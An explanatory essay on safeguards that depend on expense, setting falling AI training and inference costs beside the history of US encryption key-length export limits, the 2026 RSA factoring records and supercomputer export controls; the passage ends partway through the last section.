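# Safeguards That Depend on Cost as AI Compute Gets Cheaper

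## How expense protects, and how fast AI computing gets cheaper

Cost friction is the protection that comes from an act being expensive, slow or laborious. Unlike a prohibition, it needs no rule or enforcer, because people who can't pay, or who don't think the result is worth the price, don't attempt the act. Several safeguards in artificial intelligence (AI) work this way, at least in part. Training a powerful AI model costs more than most people can pay, and removing the protections from a finished one can take money, skill and time. These safeguards weaken as computing gets cheaper, even if no one breaks or repeals a rule.

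In many places, court records are public, so anyone may read a neighbour's divorce file. When the file was kept in a courthouse basement, reading it meant taking a morning off work and asking a clerk, and hardly anyone bothered. Putting such files online removed that privacy without changing who was allowed to read them. A file that a judge has sealed stays closed however easy it becomes to read public ones.

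The language model GPT-3 is a comparable case in AI. In 2020 its developer, OpenAI, needed at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train it. A graduate student could legally have done the same but could not have afforded it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Expense also makes some rules easier to enforce, such as European and American laws that attach duties to very large training runs, because so few organisations can afford one.

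### Models, operations and weights

An AI model of this sort is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Training consists of arithmetic, so its size can be measured by counting the steps. Each step, a single addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a training run is its training compute.

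Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. GPT-3 took about a thousand times as many, and GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have now likely passed 10²⁶. Developers train models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of the spending goes to one company, Nvidia.

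Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. It changes how the model behaves and costs far less than the original training. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the parameters, or weights, for download. Publication also removes most of the cost barrier around a model, because whoever downloads the weights gets the product of the training run without paying for it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a handful to run, and that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

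### Two numbers behind one bill

For someone who has to train the model from scratch, the bill is a product:

cost of an ability = operations needed × price per operation

Better chips lower the price per operation. The usual measure is hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. Better training methods and data lower the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and express it as the factor by which that number shrinks each year.

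Training gets cheaper when computing power costs less and when training needs less of it, and the two effects multiply. For example, Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. They also report that, over the longer run, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years (1.4-fold a year) and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months (2.5-fold a year). Together, these trends imply a fall of about 3.6-fold a year, close to the observed rate.

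The best figure for current chips comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Its *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. New chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 sells for about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of its P100, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

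The figure is based on the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets, which real workloads don't reach, and on purchase prices, although most small actors rent. It also values Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at close to production cost, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outsider.

### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency run from 3 to 60

Estimates for algorithmic efficiency are much less settled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four of them into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) got 6, 10 or 20, depending on the method. The highest estimate, about 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*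 (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though another way of averaging gave him 16.

Part of the spread is statistical noise. Scher fixes a level of ability, finds the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and draws a line through those models. The slope is the yearly rate. Few models have both a published test score and a decent compute estimate, so each line rests on only two to eight points. The slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. The figure of 60 comes from a weighted average of the logarithms, which the steepest lines pull upward. Short intervals between models make the noise worse. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the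 compute. Over a year, that rate would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

A critic commenting on Scher's post objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the result fell from 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim, but not the complaint that a method with such widely varying outputs is unreliable. When the two compared forecasts for one level of ability, the critic's came to about a 13-fold fall in a year, which Scher also thought quite likely.

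The studies also measure different things. The standard figure of 3-fold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage that turned ordinary language models into "reasoning" models and produced much of the recent gain. Scher counts both stages and measures catch-up, meaning how little computing anyone needs to reach an ability that somebody has already reached. The 2024 paper comes closer to measuring the progress leading developers make through better methods.

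Catch-up goes faster partly because of distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Catch-up is still the right thing to measure for a safeguard that relies on expense, because the worry is that someone else will reach the same ability cheaply. But the fast rates depend on there being a stronger model whose outputs the follower can obtain.

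People with tiny budgets may see costs fall more slowly than the headline rates suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations one at a time in small training runs and measured the loss. Together with the published literature, those experiments explained less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest appeared only in larger runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM design by 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given. These conclusions are an extrapolation, though, because they reach to 10²³ FLOP and the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

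Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that cleaner and better-targeted training data explain most of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency, and points to data-labelling firms with revenues of around $1 billion each, much of it apparently from AI laboratories. A count of operations leaves out that spending. Some of the apparent saving is therefore a cost that has moved from computing to data, where it still keeps out anyone who can neither pay it nor copy the result.

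Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, covering all stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200. For judging safeguards, about 10 to 20 seems a fair central figure. Three is probably too low for catch-up, as Scher's critic agreed, and 60 depends heavily on how one averages.

### The price of running a model

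For acts that require only running a model, the relevant cost is the price of use. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The median listed price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Token prices can overstate the fall in the cost of an answer, because newer reasoning models produce many more tokens per answer.

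Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To isolate the technical part of the fall, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company may offer, so that competition removes the profit margin. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. The rate also varied with the score. On a graduate-level science test, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

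Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Both this rise and the falling cost of older abilities affect who can use which abilities.

### Chip rents rose in 2026

The purchase price of a given chip was still falling slowly in 2025. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from the previous generation, at $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. But rental prices rose in 2026. On September 7 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month, Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips were apparently using old ones instead. Ten days later the cloud company Nebius announced price increases of 17% to 21% on four Nvidia models from October 1, and about 41% on one class of rented server memory,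 according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026).

How far rents rose depends on the measure used. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rise is clearer for the newer B200. Ornn put its rental price at $6.75 an hour in early September, and a late-November reading in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) was $9.52, about 40% higher, though the two figures may not share a method.

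Even so, the cost of an ability keeps falling. With rents up 20% over a year and the operations needed cut to a third, the bill drops to 40% of what it was. Rents would have to triple within the year to offset even the slowest of the usual catch-up estimates. But a shortage affects renters most, and they are mostly the smaller actors whom cost friction keeps out. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025 and uses purchase prices, so it doesn't reflect this shortage.

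### How much time a safeguard buys

Suppose an act would cost C today without a safeguard, and the safeguard multiplies that by k, its cost multiplier. Suppose also that the cost of the act falls by a factor r every year, so that after t years the guarded act costs kC / rᵗ. A buyer who has exactly C to spend could have acted at once without the safeguard. With it, the buyer must wait until kC / rᵗ = C, that is, until rᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

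t = ln k / ln r

A buyer with less than C would have had to wait anyway, and the safeguard adds the same ln k / ln r to that wait. A buyer with more than C but less than kC waits less than ln k / ln r, and one who can already pay kC doesn't wait at all.

A safeguard that makes an act ten times as expensive therefore delays it by about 2.1 years if costs fall 3-fold a year, and by about 0.56 years (just under seven months) if they fall 60-fold. The table also gives the delay for larger multipliers and for the case where only chips improve.

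| Cost multiplier k | Chips only (r = 1.49) | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the multiplier, doubling the delay means squaring the multiplier. A defender who has made an act ten times as costly must make it a hundred times as costly to double the delay. The 22% rise in rents in 2026, if it lasted, would be a multiplier of 1.22, which at r = 3 gives a delay of a little over two months.

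The arithmetic leans on several assumptions, and most of them err on the side of too long a delay:

- The rate r should cover both parts of the bill. The figures of 3 and 60 are for algorithms alone, and including chips that improve 1.49-fold a year turns 3 into about 4.5, which cuts the delay for k = 10 from 2.1 years to 1.5.
- The buyer's budget stays fixed. Spending on frontier training runs has in fact grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A buyer whose budget grew like that would wait just under a year at r = 3.
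- The multiplier k holds steady. If somebody finds a cheaper way round the safeguard, k itself shrinks.
- Every buyer pays separately. If the first one to succeed publishes the result, as with a set of downloadable weights, the wait ends for everybody on that day.
- Money is the only obstacle. Where skill, data or access to chips also stand in the way, the real delay is longer than the formula gives.

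Treating the rate as constant is also a rough approximation, since the hardware record includes a year and a half of near-stagnation followed by annual doubling. Over a delay of a few months, the timing of a single chip generation or training method can matter more than the average rate.

### Who gains when compute gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance over time, so those who already spend the most reach levels that nobody had reached before. They illustrate this with three kinds of actor: large investors at the frontier, companies with serious but smaller budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little money. A new ability, "Capability X", first appears among the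 large investors. As efficiency improves, the companies can train a model that has it, and eventually the individuals and academic groups can too. By then the large investors have reached higher levels of performance.

The delay formula gives the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present ability. For an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget, that is ln 1,000 / ln r years, or three years if costs fall 10-fold annually. If the leader's spending stays flat over that time, the same fall in costs raises its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms and, here, cheaper chips) a thousand-fold too, so the gap between them stays the same. In practice the gap has tended to widen, because leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their best methods to themselves. Distillation helps followers reach an existing level cheaply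 but, according to a footnote in the Epoch AI essay, doesn't take anyone past the best model available to learn from. It therefore strengthens the access effect without changing the performance effect.

Whether a lasting lead protects people depends on the danger. If a stronger model can find and fix software flaws before a weaker one exploits them, the leaders' advantage protects others too, and Heim and Pilz suggest using it that way. They call the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread the "critical period", and want governments to use it to prepare. In fields that favour the attacker, a better model elsewhere may not help much; biology is the usual example. The risk there depends on the absolute level of ability that a small budget can buy, which only goes up. For the same reason, Barnett argues, any cap on training compute would have to fall as efficiency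 improves.

The lead can also shrink when performance nears a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending improves it very little and latecomers catch up. If a harmful task had a similar ceiling, the leaders would have no lasting advantage in defending against it. Some worrying tools were also never expensive. Pilz and colleagues mention specialised models that predict how pathogens interact with their hosts, which might help a weapons programme without a large training run. They cite AlphaFold, which used a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, to show how little a powerful biological model can need.

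## Export limits on encryption key length, 1992 to 2000

During the 1990s the United States government restricted the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the decade, companies could export ordinary software only if its keys were short. A short key protects data only by making it expensive to guess the key, so an attacker who can pay for enough guesses will find it.

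### Keys and brute-force search

An encryption key is a number, and its length in bits (binary digits) determines how many keys are possible. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows of no flaw in the cipher can still use a brute-force search, trying one key after another until the data decrypts into something readable. On average, this takes 2³⁹ attempts, half the total.

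Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, because every old key can now end in either a 0 or a 1. Searching all 56-bit keys therefore takes 65,536 times as much work as searching all 40-bit keys. The search can also be split among machines. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that twice as much hardware finds the key in half the time, so a richer attacker gets faster results at the same cost per key.

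### Scarce strong encryption and weak exports

Part of US policy was to try to make strong encryption hard to get outside the country. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but until the end of 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed the kind of licence that applied to weapons. Anyone abroad who wanted a strong cipher had to write it, buy it from a non-American supplier or find a smuggled copy.

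The other friction was the short key in the products that were exported. Under a 1992 arrangement with software publishers, mass-market programs could be exported after a quick review if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. Longer keys needed case-by-case approval, which the government gave for some purposes, such as financial transactions with 56-bit keys. Netscape therefore shipped its web browser in two editions, one with 128-bit keys for the American market and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. The cipher on DVDs, from the same period, also had a 40-bit key. In theory, a key of that length would stop a casual snoop but not an agency with many computers.

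Lotus negotiated a variant that makes the intention unusually clear. From 1996, the international edition of its Notes software used 64-bit keys, but attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the National Security Agency (NSA) could decrypt. The NSA then had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64, which takes about 17 million times as much work.

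### What a search cost in late 1995

In August 1995, two French graduate students found a 40-bit Netscape key in a few days. They used idle time on the École Polytechnique's computers, and Blaze and colleagues note that the search cost the students and their school nothing.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted to sell stronger encryption abroad, hired seven cryptographers to work out what key lengths businesses needed. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), their report apparently came out of a one-day meeting in Chicago. The report priced three kinds of equipment for testing keys. Ordinary computers were slow but free to anyone who already had access to them. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can reconfigure for a single task, cost about $200 and tested 30 million keys a second,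 a thousand times as many as a PC. A custom chip cost $10 and could test 200 million keys a second, but someone first had to pay for the design and a production run.

The table gives the average time each attacker would need and the key length that, according to the report, was enough to protect against that attacker in late 1995.

| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed |
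|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | almost nothing | idle computers | 1 week | infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | FPGA | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 |
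| Big company | $10 million | custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

If the equipment ran continuously for three years, a 40-bit key cost eight cents to break on FPGAs and a tenth of a cent on custom chips. A 56-bit key cost $5,000 on FPGAs and $38 on custom chips. So by 1995, 40-bit keys stopped hardly anyone who wanted to read one particular message. They gave slightly more protection against bulk reading, because each message had its own key and breaking a million keys would have cost $80,000 on FPGAs.

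### How a 40-bit search cheapens over ten years

The $400 card must test 2³⁹ keys on average, about 550 billion, which takes a little over five hours at 30 million keys a second. Blaze and colleagues assume that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law. That gives 6.7 doublings in ten years, or about a 100-fold increase. By 2005, a $400 card should therefore find the key in three minutes, for less than a tenth of a cent.

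In the earlier delay formula, costs fall by a factor r of about 1.59 a year. Each extra bit doubles the cost of an attack, which offsets 18 months of falling costs. A defender in 2005 would therefore need keys six or seven bits longer to keep the protection of 1995. Following the same reasoning, the report recommends at least 75 bits for immediate use and, for new systems whose secrets should last 20 years, about 14 bits more, which it rounds up to a total of 90.

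If attackers can break keys one bit longer every 18 months, a 56-bit key should have lasted 24 years longer than a 40-bit key. The public breaks of the two lengths came only two to three years apart. The 18-month rule assumes that an attacker's budget and type of equipment stay the same, but both changed between the breaks.

### The fall of 56-bit DES

The most widely used 56-bit cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM and the NSA developed in the 1970s and the US government adopted in 1977. Critics said at the time that a machine costing about $20 million could recover a key a day. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul assume in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* that DES gave businesses an adequate margin of security only until 1982, when its first review was scheduled, but DES stayed in use for two more decades.

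RSA Data Security ran public contests with cash prizes to test how quickly short keys could be broken. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. A volunteer network of many thousands of computers took 96 days to find a 56-bit DES key that spring, and another network took 39 days early in 1998. Officials found the first DES result reassuring. FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress that linking thousands of computers for four months to read one message would be no help in a kidnapping case.

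The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, responded by building a machine with more than 1,500 custom chips that tested about 90 billion keys a second and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 it won a DES contest in 56 hours, which was somewhat lucky, since an average search at that speed takes about four and a half days. Six months later, the machine and a volunteer network together found a DES key in 22 hours.

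The EFF's machine supports the 1996 report's conclusion, but its cost per key was more than 25 times the report's estimate. Spread over three years of continuous use, the machine's $250,000 cost comes to about $1,000 a key, compared with the report's $38. The report's estimate was based on faster chips in larger numbers and left out the cost of designing them, and its sponsor had an interest in a low figure. But a 25-fold difference in cost is equivalent to less than five bits of key length, which falling computing costs would offset in about seven years. The EFF also published its designs, so the next builder could skip much of the engineering.

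### Why strong encryption spread anyway

Exporters had to use weak keys, but the controls could keep strong encryption scarce abroad only until someone copied it there. Breaking a 40-bit key reveals one message, and the attacker must repeat the work to read the next. Releasing a strong program abroad is a one-time break, because once one party has borne the cost or risk, everyone else can copy the program for almost nothing. Phil Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with 128-bit keys, appeared in the United States in 1991 and reached foreign computers almost at once. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also printed PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in books. The export rules didn't cover books, so volunteers in Europe could legally scan the pages and rebuild the software.

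Foreign programmers also wrote their own strong encryption software. The Australian Eric Young published SSLeay, a free library of strong ciphers for web software, in 1995. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. Such software made the controls less effective, and American firms lost more customers to competitors whom the rules didn't bind. The US government tried to extend the controls abroad in December 1998, when 33 countries agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but the agreement left out freely available software.

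Businesses then came to need the strong encryption whose export the government was restricting. Online shopping and banking depend on encryption, and a browser with a cipher widely known to be breakable did little to build trust in either. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

The controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued the government in 1995. He argued that source code is speech, so a licence requirement amounts to censorship in advance. A federal district court agreed in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals did too in May 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel of judges, and the government changed its rules before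 the rehearing. Officials had to take the possibility of a binding final ruling into account, though Bernstein never got one.

### From 40 bits to no limit

The government relaxed the limits in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in key recovery, a scheme in which a third party holds a spare key for the police. In September 1998, two months after the EFF's result, it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it removed the limit on key length for retail products, which companies could then export to almost any country after a single technical review. Publishers of open source code only had to notify the government.

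Cheaper computing explains part of this. It made first 40-bit and then 56-bit keys impossible to defend in public, and the timing of the 1998 step suggests a connection. But the 40-bit limit was never much of an obstacle to a determined attacker. At the rate of decline the report assumes, searching for a 40-bit key three years earlier would have cost four times as much, or about 32 cents. Even if the cruder chips of 1992 raised that to several dollars, the weakness the French students exposed had been there from the beginning.

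If cheaper computing had been the government's only problem, it could have kept its advantage by raising the limit two bits every three years, but it gave up the limit instead. Searching for a 128-bit key was far from feasible in 1992 and still was in 2000, so falling search costs can't explain the decision to allow exports of 128-bit products. Foreign supply, commercial pressure and the courts explain it much better. Cheaper computing did contribute indirectly, because home computers could now run ciphers that had once needed special hardware or a mainframe, which gave millions of people a use for them.

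### Leftover export keys in 2015

The 2000 rules made weak encryption unnecessary, but existing software still included it. Web servers and browsers agree on a cipher when they connect, and many still accepted the old export ciphers so that they could work with older software. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between the browser and the server downgrade a modern connection to the short keys used for export in the 1990s.

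FREAK involved RSA, a public-key system. The owner of an RSA key publishes a large number and keeps secret the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. Anyone who can factor the published number into those primes has the secret key. Known methods of factoring are far faster than trial and error, so RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys discussed so far, at least ten times as long according to Blaze and colleagues. The export limit for RSA keys was 512 bits.

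In 1999, factoring a 512-bit number was still a serious obstacle. *Integer factorization records* describes how a large group worked from January to August to factor RSA-155, a number of that length, and then needed nine days on a Cray supercomputer for the final stages. By the time the FREAK flaw became public, Nadia Heninger could factor a 512-bit key in under eight hours on rented Amazon machines for about $100. More than a third of the secure websites with browser-trusted certificates accepted export keys at that time.

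The Logjam attack targeted a different method of agreeing on keys, Diffie–Hellman, whose export version also had a 512-bit limit. Most of the affected servers used the same few standard numbers. After about a week of computation on one of these numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in around a minute. Attackers could therefore do most of the computation once instead of repeating it for each victim. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

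An expiry date would have prevented most of this. In September 2026, the newsletter TLDR (2026) carried a post by Matthew McPherrin, who had factored the 512-bit RSA keys of a 1990s certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities. With the keys, McPherrin could issue certificates in the company's name. But the company's own certificates expired in 2003, so only very old browsers on computers with their clocks set back would accept the ones he issued.

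### The RSA records of September 2026

RSA Data Security published a list of numbers for anyone to factor, and the largest one factored shows roughly what a public effort can achieve. In 2020 six researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, with computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The record then stood for six years.

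On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250 in 2020, told Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as RSA-250. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical write-up, reports that the run took 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and finished in roughly two weeks. Lu used the established algorithm and open-source software. The saving came from moving the heavy parts of the calculation to GPUs, which made sieving, the longest stage, about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work. Cognition's Devin coding agents helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the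 runs.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). At the price per GPU-hour implied by Lu's estimate, that much computing would cost a little over $900,000, though *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the GPUs were idle.

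Engineering produced a tenfold saving on sieving, equal to about five years of Moore's law. The need for such engineering used to be a barrier in itself, because few people could rewrite factoring software for new hardware and it took them a long time. The agents reduced that labour, but it is hard to tell by how much from two cases, since Lu and Weis are both experienced engineers with access to large clusters. A novice with the same agents might not have succeeded.

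An 862-bit RSA key is about as hard to break as a 74-bit symmetric key, by the conversion in *New RSA number factored*. That is just under the 75 bits that the 1996 report estimated would hold off an intelligence agency. Some old systems still use 1,024-bit RSA keys. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) judged that breaking one would cost "many millions of dollars", and that still looks right. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it would take about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or about $28 million at Lu's price. The cost is already falling. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and another to forge signatures made with them.

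### Why long keys last

Modern encryption also depends on attacks being expensive. It has held up through decades of falling computing costs because a longer key adds far more work for an attacker than for the user. Blaze and colleagues observe that encrypting with 128 bits takes little more computing than encrypting with 40. The extra 88 bits double the attacker's search 88 times. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a 128-bit search would take 132 years to become as cheap as a 40-bit search was in 1995. At the slower recent pace of AI chips, it would take 150 years.

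To double the time before cheaper compute makes an attack affordable, a defender has to square the factor by which the safeguard multiplies the attacker's cost. Most defenders can't afford to keep doing this, but a cipher designer can do it by adding the same number of bits to the key again. The attacker's cost grows exponentially with key length, so the delay grows in proportion to key length, while the defender's own costs barely rise. The 40-bit limit failed because the law stopped exporters from using longer keys to gain this delay.

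RSA gets a weaker version of the same bargain. The work of the best known factoring method on a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

which is slower than exponential growth in the number of bits. Going from 896 bits to 2,048, the usual minimum today, multiplies the attacker's work by about 3.5 × 10¹⁰, on the estimate of *Is RSA broken?*. That is 35 doublings for 1,152 extra bits, or one for every 33. The owner's work in using the secret key grows roughly with the cube of the length, so it rises about twelvefold. The site warns that its ratio ignores memory and communication limits, and an extrapolation over ten orders of magnitude can't be exact, but the gap is wide enough to absorb a good deal of error.

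All of this assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. A large quantum computer would provide one for RSA, because the work needed to break a key would grow so slowly with its length that longer keys would help little. The US standards agency NIST therefore plans to deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices by a research version of Claude. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, while the other three support the security of lattice encryption. According to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the attack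 weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly and would still need an impossible number of operations. But a better method of attack can suddenly break keys that would have withstood decades of cheaper chips, and no choice of key length fully protects against that.

Longer keys also protect only messages that have not yet been sent. Anyone who recorded a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in 1996 can now decrypt it at almost no cost, and officials worry that other governments are storing today's traffic to decrypt once they have a quantum computer. The right key length therefore depends on how long the message must stay secret, which may be only a few days for a payment. Blaze and colleagues give medical records as an example of data that may need protection for a person's lifetime.

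## Export limits on computer speed, 1990s to 2006

While the United States was limiting exports of encryption, it was also limiting the speed of the computers its companies could sell abroad. A company needed a licence from the Commerce Department to export a computer above a certain speed to Russia or China. Officials wanted to keep other countries from using fast machines to design nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes or track submarines.

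A country without a licensed supercomputer could still do such work by smuggling one, building one or making do with slower machines, but each option took time, money and skill. This extra effort shrank as ordinary computers got faster, and the government raised the export limit almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002.

### What the limit measured

From 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of about ten named models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) explain in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, that the measure combined the speed of a computer's processing elements with the length of the numbers they handled. One MTOPS was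 roughly a million floating-point operations a second, though the measure also covered other operations. MTOPS measured a rate, whereas the compute thresholds in today's AI laws count the total operations in a training run.

Officials could calculate a machine's rating from its specifications without running any software on it. But the formula largely ignored how quickly the machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office).

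### Four tiers of countries

From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed one above 2,000. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

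In a law for the 1998 fiscal year, Congress also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to any Tier 3 buyer. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

### How far the limit rose

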